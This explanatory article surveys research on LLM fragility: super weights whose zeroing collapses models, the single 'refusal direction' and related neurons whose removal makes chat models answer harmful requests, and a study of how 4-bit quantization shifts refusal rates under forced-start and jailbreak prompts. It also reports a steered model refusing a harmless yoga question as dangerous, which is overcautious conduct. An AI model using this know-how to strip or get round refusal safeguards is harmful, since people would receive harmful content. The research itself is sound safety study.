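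They also help explain why a model with a super weight can tolerate random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 typically changes a super weight of 0.5 by only 0.2 percent. Errors are dangerous when they replace most of the value, such as removing the weight or flipping its sign bit, which changes it by twice its size.

Smaller errors can still be harmful when they affect many outliers together. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights that they ranked as most important in the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and froze the rest. The trained weights changed by 8 percent on average, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the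 down projections of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, though they ran this control only once. Training adjusts weights jointly to lower the loss on the training examples, so the result is better evidence about coordinated changes than about accidental errors of the same size.

### Removing super weights from other models

Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of a down projection. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and that of the output spike gives its row. The search needs only one prompt. They published the coordinates for several open models. Most had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move them.

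Subramanian and colleagues zeroed super weights at published coordinates in five models, and all five collapsed:

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
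| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

These changes are tiny in norm. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so zeroing two of them changes the model by a norm of at most 1.2. The source of the Llama-3-8B coordinates used in the replication is unclear, because the researchers credit them to Yu and colleagues, whose table does not list that model.

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet the damaged model still answered 60.5 percent of the questions correctly. The test counts whichever of four fixed answers has the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so a model can answer correctly while giving all four tiny probabilities, as long as the right one is the least unlikely. Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that a larger model has more capacity to absorb the damage. That explanation is doubtful, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large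 and their scores fell to chance. Another possible reason is that they zeroed only two of OLMo-7B's four published super weights.

For five further models, Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down projections. The models were three newer Llama models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04 and accuracy by less than half a point. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models.

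The five models may still have super weights, because this experiment ranked weights by size, which is a poor way to find them. In Llama-7B, weights larger than the super weight turned out to be dispensable. *Bug or Feature²* reports that, in the model it examined, the down-projection weights in the layers with spikes were no larger than those elsewhere. A fairly large weight becomes critical when its input is huge, and a ranking by size ignores the input. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the spike method may find critical weights that their ranking missed. The spike method also seems to give consistent results. When they ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 different passages, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

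In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the spike method to one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, and found four super weights in one early down projection. The original model solved 3x + 7 = 25 step by step. With the four weights removed, it repeated fragments of words, while removing random weights left its answer unchanged. This is a sample output and not a measured score, but it is hard to explain if Llama-3.2-1B has no super weights.

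### Weights that can stand in for one another

A second weakness of the test on the five models is that it removed only two weights from each. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that some models keep working after losing almost any part of a critical group of neurons and collapse only when the whole group is gone. They studied neurons, which are single entries in a component's output, rather than single weights. They added strong noise to the model's input and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

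All 21 models they tested, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, reached that point after 3 to 45 neurons. Most of the critical neurons were in down projections, in the first or last layers. Each model's critical neurons stayed the same when the researchers changed the text or its language. The damage did not depend on the number format either, since perplexity rose by practically the same amount in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

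For two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues zeroed every possible combination:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,586,000 | 387,000 |

The four super weights that Su and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B feed four different outputs of one down projection. If these outputs are the four critical neurons, each super weight produces its own spike, and any one spike is enough to keep the model working. Both counts could be four by coincidence. If this explanation is right, zeroing two super weights in Llama-3.2-1B would have raised perplexity by only about a tenth, even if Subramanian and colleagues had picked the right ones. An accidental error would also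 have to hit all four super weights to destroy the model.

Larger models also fail abruptly when a group of critical neurons is zeroed. Asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent with one critical neuron zeroed, 46 percent with two and 0.0005 percent with three. With their critical neurons zeroed, three models of about this size scored exactly zero on seven tests, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing would have earned some points. They presumably no longer produced anything the test software could read as an answer. Such a model could not help with a harmful request either, though Qin and colleagues did not test refusal.

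Some of the larger counts are less informative. Collapse in Qwen2.5-32B required removing 45 neurons, and perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. Since the procedure removes neurons in order of rank, the 45 may include many that contribute nothing to the collapse.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. This spreads the work over more weights, which might be expected to make any single weight less important. Su and colleagues found that these models still depend on a tiny number of "super experts", whose down projections produce the massive activations. They removed the super experts from four models and measured the results:

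| Model | Super experts | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2 → 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3 → 43.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8 → 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6 → 1.8 |

Removing the same number of random experts changed almost nothing.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse of OLMo-7B's result. Its perplexity stayed lower than that of many intact models, but it could no longer do the tasks it was tested on. This is partly because Su and colleagues gave it harder tests than the first three models, mostly mathematics and programming problems that it solves by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Without its super experts, it repeated the same words until it reached the length limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved similarly in its reasoning mode, and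 its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 88.0 to 1.4 percent. Perplexity measures each prediction after correct text, so it misses errors that build up when a model continues from its own output.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found one super weight in each of the three super experts. Removing only these three weights, rather than the whole experts, made the model repeat itself. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), an informal test published by the company Ceramic, found super weights in the same three experts. Without these weights, the model answered ordinary questions with strings of asterisks and digits. It still scored above chance on a 570-question sample of MMLU, because Wesel checked only which of the four answer letters was most probable.

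The other three mixture-of-experts models in Wesel's test also had activation spikes, but they still wrote coherent text after he zeroed the weights that the spikes pointed to. Some spikes appeared only for one prompt and vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a search with a single prompt can produce false candidates. Wesel suggests that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable. According to him, Qwen3 enforces this balance over much larger batches of text than the other models, so its experts can specialise more. He did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs. Alternatively, the models may depend on a group of weights, as Llama-3.2-1B seems to, and removing a few candidates would not reveal this.

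It is less certain why losing massive activations does so much damage. Su and colleagues point to attention sinks. An attention head's shares must sum to one, so they have to go to some token even when the head has no useful information to add. Models learn to direct this attention to a token that contributes very little, usually the first, and the massive activation marks that token. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by about 90 percent. It also fell when Wesel removed only the super weights.

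Yu and colleagues, however, found that attention sinks survived the removal of super weights, although text quality did not. The two results may be compatible. Removing all three super experts eliminated the massive activations of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas a quarter of the super activation remained in Llama-7B. In the rescaling example above, a spike at a quarter of its size still dominates the vector, so the token could still act as a sink in later layers. If so, a model can collapse without losing its sinks.

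### Keeping outliers at high precision

Quantization usually stores the largest and smallest weight of each group almost exactly, because they define the ends of the range. Subramanian and colleagues found that the super weights in OLMo-1B are on average 58 times as large as their neighbours, so a super weight will often be one of these two values. Rounding then barely changes it, but it widens the group's range, which increases the step size and therefore the rounding error in its neighbours. The super weight is more at risk if the software clips outliers to a narrower range before rounding.

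To protect both, Yu and colleagues proposed clipping the outliers, rounding all the weights to 4 bits, and then restoring the super weight to its original 16-bit value. With this method, accuracy fell less steeply than with plain rounding as they enlarged the groups to save memory. Apple, where Yu did this work as an intern, recommends the approach for phones and other devices with little memory.

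Existing methods already protected super weights without identifying them. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05 percent of weights in 16 bits, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that these include the super weights. AWQ enlarges important weights before rounding them, and it multiplied the super weight of Llama-7B by 12.

Rounding activations requires similar care. Yu and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, with and without keeping the super activation in 16 bits. They compared the results with SmoothQuant, an established method that needs sample data to rescale every activation channel. SmoothQuant does not work on the OLMo models, and they did not run it on Mistral-7B.

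| WikiText-2 perplexity | Original | Plain 8-bit | Super activation kept in 16 bits | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | – |

In OLMo-7B, protecting a single number in each array of activations from ordinary 8-bit rounding removed about three quarters of the damage the rounding caused. The same protection made almost no difference in Mistral-7B, although that model can't produce coherent text without its super weight. A model can therefore depend heavily on an outlier and still lose little when 8-bit rounding changes the outlier's value.

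Some newer designs may avoid the problem by preventing the outliers from forming. Su and colleagues describe several changes to attention that let a head contribute nothing without needing a sink token. Researchers at Qwen added a gate after the attention step that can shut off a head's output, and they report that this improved performance and eliminated the outliers. Another design, Softpick, does not require the attention shares to sum to one. Without massive activations, a single weight in an early down projection should have much less influence, but none of the removal studies, including the one by Su and colleagues, tested a model with such attention. These studies also covered only open models, because the test requires access to the weights, so it is unknown whether the leading closed models have super weights.

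## The activation direction behind refusal

A model that loses its super weights loses nearly all its abilities at once, but a model can also lose only its ability to refuse. It still writes fluently and passes the same tests, but it answers harmful requests that it used to decline. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, produced this effect in 13 open chat models by removing one direction from the residual stream. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

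A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, one for each entry of a vector. For vectors with two entries, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction of length 1. A vector's component along this direction combines both of its entries. For (3, 4) the component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and for (4, −3) it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The residual stream has thousands of entries, so a direction in it is a pattern of thousands of numbers.

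### Finding the direction and testing its role

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format inserts after the user's message, when the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

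Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, and subtracting the averages removes what both sets share. Each layer and token position has its own r. The researchers kept the one that most affected refusal on a separate set of prompts while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless ones.

The difference between the averages does not show that r causes refusal, because r might reflect only the differences in topic and vocabulary between harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested whether it does with two interventions. To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, they set the component along r to zero at every layer and token, then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Models that had refused nearly all of these requests now refused far fewer, and a safety classifier found harmful content in the replies.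 To test whether the direction is sufficient, they added r to the activations at one layer while the models answered 100 everyday instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

They also tested six of the models on 159 HarmBench requests, where a classifier counted the replies that actually supplied harmful content:

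| Model | Original | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Qwen, the result hardly depends on the system prompt. The Llama-2 models, whose default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, gave few harmful replies with that prompt present. Written instructions can apparently keep a model from complying even without the direction, so calling the direction "necessary" is too strong for Llama-2 with its default prompt. The last column also combines two changes, removing the direction and removing the system prompt, because the original models kept their system prompts.

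The change had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, the ARC science questions and GSM8K changed by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. An engineer who checked only standard test scores would probably not notice the change.

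A smaller experiment suggests that the models also use this direction in normal operation. Arditi and colleagues found a meaningless string of text that, placed after a harmful request, stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string reduced the component along r to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one such string on one model.

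### A direction is not a weight

The word "single" in the paper's title counts directions, and no single weight holds a direction. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, 65 matrices write to the stream: the table of starting vectors and one output matrix for each attention and feed-forward block. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the component of the stream along it is a sum over all of them:

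r̂ · x = r̂ · (starting vector) + Σ r̂ · (attention outputs) + Σ r̂ · (feed-forward outputs)

A weight in a down projection affects only one entry of the stream. A typical entry of r̂ has magnitude 1/√4096, or 1/64, so only about 1/64 of any change in that entry lies along r. Removing the direction by editing weights would require changing nearly every weight in all 65 matrices.

These changes are small and have rank one in each matrix, so every column of changes is a multiple of the same vector, r. If a matrix writes about equally in all 4,096 directions, the part along r accounts for 1/4,096 of its squared norm. Removing that part changes the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6 percent. The random noise that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated in tests by Chen and colleagues was roughly a tenth as large as typical weights. A coordinated change can therefore affect refusal far more than random noise several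 times its size.

Accidental errors rarely have this form. A bit flip changes only one weight, while random noise changes all of them, but the error in each column points in a different direction and the errors in one layer are unrelated to those in the next. These errors have some component along r, but they rarely cancel what the matrices write in that direction, for the same reason that a random change rarely lines up with a gradient.

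A systematic error could come closer. Developers often store the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, which consists of low-rank matrices that the software adds to many of the model's weight matrices. If an adapter held a model's safety training and the software failed to load it, or scaled it wrongly, the error would be coordinated and low-rank. Further training could also be a cause, since Arditi and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless.

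An operation that added the same wrong vector at every layer would be less selective, but its errors along r would add up across layers instead of cancelling. An engineer can look for such a bias by projecting the activations of the build and the original model onto r and comparing the results.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

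λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Directions sampled from inside a cone could both suppress and induce refusal, although more of the samples had a weak effect as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in the smaller Qwen models.

Directions at right angles may still share a mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, a second often became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions. They then looked for directions whose strength did not change at any layer when they removed the others. They found several, with weaker effects as the search went on. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more than removing the mean-difference direction did, which is good evidence for several partly separate mechanisms. The number of mechanisms is uncertain, because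 the search used the same target replies for every direction.

The optimised directions also had fewer side effects. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered Llama-3 8B's TruthfulQA score from 52.8 to 48.7, while removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 51.0. The mean-difference direction is computed by averaging over prompts, which apparently captures some features unrelated to refusal.

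Another revision separates recognising harm from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a different refusal direction at the tokens after it, and jailbreaks could affect one without the other. Ifebi and colleagues looked for the same split by translating harmful requests into 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8 percent of them in the five languages with the most training data, but over 70 percent on average in the nine with the least. In four of these nine (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the activations represented the harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

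That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The harmless versions differed from the harmful ones only in the words that made them harmful, so the classifier may have detected particular words rather than a judgement of harm. If the separation is real, a perturbation can weaken refusal by damaging either the recognition of harm or the response to it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. The refused prompts included requests for hate speech or help with crimes, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Fresh samples of the same kind gave cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain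 the differences. Chance does not explain the overlap either, since two random directions in a stream of this size have a cosine of about 0.02. Part of the overlap may come from the harmless prompts, because most of the directions were calculated using the same pool of them.

The directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations, a technique called steering. They chose 200 prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to between 92 and 100 percent. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B mostly behaved the same way, though the direction for incomplete questions had less effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The wording of the refusals differed between directions. Gemma's refusals cited the limits of a machine when it was steered along the direction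 for questions that treat it as a person, and safety or ethics when it was steered along the direction for inappropriate topics.

This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because rates near 100 percent leave little room for differences. Removing the directions revealed larger ones. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that the models no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
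|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 14.1% | 39.1% | 73.5% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The general safety direction accounts for only 1.8 percent in Gemma, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that removing it made refusals of unsafe requests collapse. The result for the mixture is easier to interpret. The mixture is still one direction, and Arditi and colleagues also averaged over harmful prompts from several collections. One direction can account for most refusals, but which one depends on the prompts averaged.

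These revisions cast much more doubt on the claim that refusal depends on a single direction than on the claim that it is concentrated. Five dimensions are about 0.3 percent of the residual stream in the smallest Qwen model that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, and 0.1 percent in the largest. Suppressing refusal did not require removing hundreds of directions, nor did it ruin the model's other abilities. Either result would have been evidence against concentration. Several partly independent mechanisms should still make accidental loss of refusal less likely, because an error that weakens one may leave the others intact.

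### Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) examined whether refusal is concentrated in a few of the components that write to the residual stream. They studied feed-forward neurons, the entries of the longer vector inside a feed-forward block, and measured the margin between typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and of a compliant reply, such as "Sure". In Qwen3-4B, they found 50 neurons out of 350,208, all in the last fifth of the layers, that strongly affect this margin. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the margin by 64 percent on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57 percent on 200 new prompts. Setting 50 random neurons in the same layers to zero changed it by 0.2 percent.

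The form of the reply changed on 80 percent of 520 AdvBench requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. In 296 cases, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 96 replies became hedged answers that the researchers classed as unclear. On 7 of 17 prompts about suicide, however, an unclear reply became a refusal.

A separate test in the same paper seems to contradict the low rate of compliance. With the 50 neurons zeroed, 12 of 14 prompts that the model had refused "flipped" to compliance in replies of up to 60 tokens. The paper does not reconcile the two results. The short test probably had no category for warnings, so it may have counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the reply offered no help. The count of 3 in 520 is better evidence about harmful content, though it would rise if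 some of the 96 unclear replies were useful to someone with bad intentions. Checking only for stock refusal phrases would have suggested that most of the model's refusals had gone.

Removing the refusal direction did make models comply, and the neurons' position may explain the difference. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the first four fifths of the layers, to avoid ones that only select an opening word. The 50 neurons come after those layers, when the model has probably already classified the request as harmful, so they may mainly determine the wording of the refusal. The two studies used different models, so this is only a guess.

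Each of these neurons writes to the residual stream through 2,560 weights, so all 50 involve 128,000 weights, about 0.003 percent of the model. Faults scattered across the model's weights are unlikely to disable many of these neurons. It is less clear how many the model can lose. On the 200 new prompts, zeroing the top 10 lowered the margin by 2 percent and zeroing the top 20 lowered it by 40 percent, but another comparison in the paper gives a 56 percent drop for 10.

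The result carries over to some models better than others. Zeroing 50 neurons reduced the margin by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but in Gemma-2-9B zeroing neurons had no effect at any number tested. Liu, Li and Wu also cite a study of Llama-2 in which disabling one attention head, which holds 0.006 percent of the model's weights, raised the rate of harmful compliance from 4 to 64 percent. Joad and colleagues suppressed four fifths of refusals in Gemma-2-9B by removing one activation direction, although the neuron search found no small group responsible. Refusal can evidently be concentrated in a model's activations even when the weights that produce it are widely spread.

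## What 4-bit rounding did to refusal in three chat models

Removing the refusal direction takes a coordinated change across dozens of weight matrices, which random noise almost never produces. Rounding error is a less clear case because the software computes it from the weights, though nobody chooses it to weaken refusal. In the 4-bit scheme that *Bits or permutations?* (2026) examines, rounding also sets 16 percent of the weights to exactly zero, which independent noise of the same size would not do.

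Published audits disagree about whether 4-bit chat models refuse more or less than their originals, and Kaya considered two explanations. A given model might react the same way to any weight change as large as 4-bit rounding makes, in which case the audits disagree because they tested different models. Or the reaction might depend on the particular rounding error, so that two 4-bit builds of one model could behave differently. To find out which, Kaya changed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in patterns that rounding did not produce.

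Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, had already made this comparison for general ability. They rounded the weights and activations of several models to 8 bits, and separately added artificial noise of the same norm as the rounding error. In the BLOOM models, the noise lowered accuracy on Lambada about as much as rounding did. In the LLaMA models, the two effects differed, and the noise caused a significant loss. All the models tolerated noise best when it fell mainly on large values, while noise of the same norm that fell mainly on small values almost completely destroyed performance.

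### Prompts, builds and labels

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which have three to four billion weights each. The bf16 copy of each model was treated as the original. The main 4-bit build used the default settings of MLX's conversion tool, with weights in groups of 64. Both copies received the same prompts in every comparison.

Kaya tested refusal in two settings. In the forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue a compliant reply whose first eight tokens came from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. Refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens, so any weakening should be easiest to detect here. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply itself, in response to jailbreak prompts from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Kaya explored this setting with 200 prompts and held back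 400 others for the final test.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged whether each reply did what the request asked. Llama Guard 3 provided a second opinion, and Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand without seeing which copy had written which reply. The significance test uses only the prompts on which the two copies' labels differ. If rounding has no net effect, each copy should be the one that complied on about half of those prompts.

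Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, between 10 and 14 November 2026. This makes it less likely that Kaya chose the tests to suit the results. However, the plan is a series of dated entries in a private code repository, so an outside reader must ask Kaya for the history to check the dates.

### What changed at 8 bits

Kaya ran the bf16 copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B twice on 100 prompts, and each model produced identical text both times. Any difference between builds therefore came from the weights or the arithmetic done with them. The table gives the forced-start results for the 8-bit builds, with the churn of the 4-bit builds for comparison.

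| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Churn at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift in harmful replies at 8 bits, in points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Churn at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

None of the shifts in refusal rate at 8 bits was statistically significant. Kaya attributes the changed labels to replies that were already borderline between complying and refusing. The 8-bit build therefore serves as a baseline for how many labels change when the refusal rate does not. At 4 bits, nearly one in five of Llama's labels changed, but equal numbers changed in each direction, so its refusal rate stayed the same.

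Random sampling changes about as many of Llama's labels as 4-bit rounding does. The labels differed on 18.9 percent of the prompts between two sampled runs of the original, and on 19.4 percent between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 15.1 and 18.1 percent, and the 4-bit build's labels also varied more from run to run than the original's. The main results all come from greedy decoding, but deployed chat models usually sample.

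A null is also useful because a quantized build often differs from its original in more than its weights. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found that running two unquantized models in different software changed up to 0.67 percent of their decisions, and that restarting the server with the same 4-bit build changed up to 0.92 percent.

Rounding to 8 bits sometimes changes refusal too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared eight models with fewer than two billion weights, and SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 percentage points more harmful requests at 8 bits. Their method rounds the activations as well as the weights, so Kaya's advice to use 8 bits where memory allows is safest for builds that, like Kaya's, round only the weights.

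### Two shifts in opposite directions

After 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often when the start of the reply was written for it, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts less often when it wrote the whole reply itself. The table gives the changes in percentage points, as measured by the judge model.

| Shift at 4 bits | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
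| Harmful continuations, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts, free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| Refusal of plain harmless requests | −6.4 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Refusal of harmless requests in jailbreak style | −1.0 | +5.7 | −8.6 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding raised the rate of harmful continuations from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. The judge labelled the two builds' replies differently on 101 prompts, and on 68 of these it labelled only the 4-bit build's reply harmful. With Llama Guard as the judge, the shift was 11.0 points. With only two forced tokens, the shift was still 6.8 points. With the generic opening "Sure, here is", it was 4.3 points, which is not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

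Kaya's own labels gave a much larger estimate of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, and found that only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9, a net change of 25 prompts out of 562, or 4.4 points. The remaining 15 points come from 50 pairs drawn at random from the other 461 prompts. Each pair from the larger of the two groups sampled represents about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so five or six pairs could account for nearly all of those 15 points. The labels are therefore good evidence for the direction of the shift, but not for its size.

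Part of the gap exists because Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens. Of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies, 85 percent reached this limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply and were cut off. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya counted it once it had clearly begun to deliver that content. The limit probably did not cause the shift, because on 150 prompts the shift was 4.0 points with a 128-token limit and 6.0 points with a 384-token limit.

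The judge missed many replies that Kaya counted as harmful. Abbas and colleagues show how such errors affect a comparison. If the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and correctly passes a share c of the rest, and both shares are the same for the two builds, then

measured shift = (s + c − 1) × true shift

A judge that misses harm at a constant rate shrinks a shift but cannot create or reverse one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1 percent of the replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3 percent harmful. Kaya agreed with about nine in ten of the judge's harmful labels. At those rates, the judge would register roughly 45 percent of a true shift, so its 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14. The calculation fails if the judge's error rates differed between the two builds.

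It also assumes that Kaya's labels are correct, although Kaya was the only annotator. Kaya and the judge agreed on 78 to 90 percent of replies. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.50 and 0.60. Kaya had planned to label 100 more pairs if kappa fell below 0.60, which happened for two of the models, but did not label them. Two people might not have agreed much better, since the two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.38 with four categories.

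The evidence for Llama's shift is simpler. The original complied with 45.0 percent of the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8 percent. On 54 prompts, only the original complied, and on 13, only the 4-bit build did. The 8-bit build complied 1.3 points less often than the original, a difference indistinguishable from zero. With Llama Guard as the scorer, the 4-bit build's drop was smaller, at 7.2 points. Replies three times as long gave the same result. There were no human labels in this setting.

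Llama's shift disappeared when Kaya forced the same jailbreak replies to begin with "Sure, here is", so it seems to depend on how the 4-bit model begins its reply. The 4-bit model also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent instead of 9.5, but it refused plain harmless requests as often as before. Rounding seems to have made Llama more likely to refuse requests in that style whether or not they were harmful, so these results don't show that it made Llama safer. Kaya had not registered the comparison on jailbreak-style harmless requests in advance, and it covers only 210 prompts.

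Kaya reports no significant shift for Qwen3-4B in either main test. But in the free start, its 4-bit build was 10.0 points more compliant on the 200 exploratory prompts and 3.8 points more on the held-out ones. It was also 3.8 points more compliant on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, and refused fewer harmless requests in jailbreak style. These results all point towards compliance, so rounding may have had a small effect that the main tests could not confirm. The shift shrank on the held-out prompts for both Qwen (from 10.0 to 3.8 points) and Llama (from 14.5 to 10.3), which shows why Kaya needed them.

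Neither shift looks like part of a general loss of ability. At 4 bits, Llama had the largest shift of the three models even though it lost the least likelihood. Kaya measured ability only by likelihood, though, so a test of reasoning or knowledge might have ranked the builds differently.

### Other errors of the same size

To test whether the pattern of the error mattered, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, the 4-bit weights minus the original weights, for every matrix that the conversion tool rounds. Kaya then built bf16 copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with other changes to the same matrices:

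- The mirror image subtracts E instead of adding it, so every weight moves by the same distance as under rounding but in the opposite direction.
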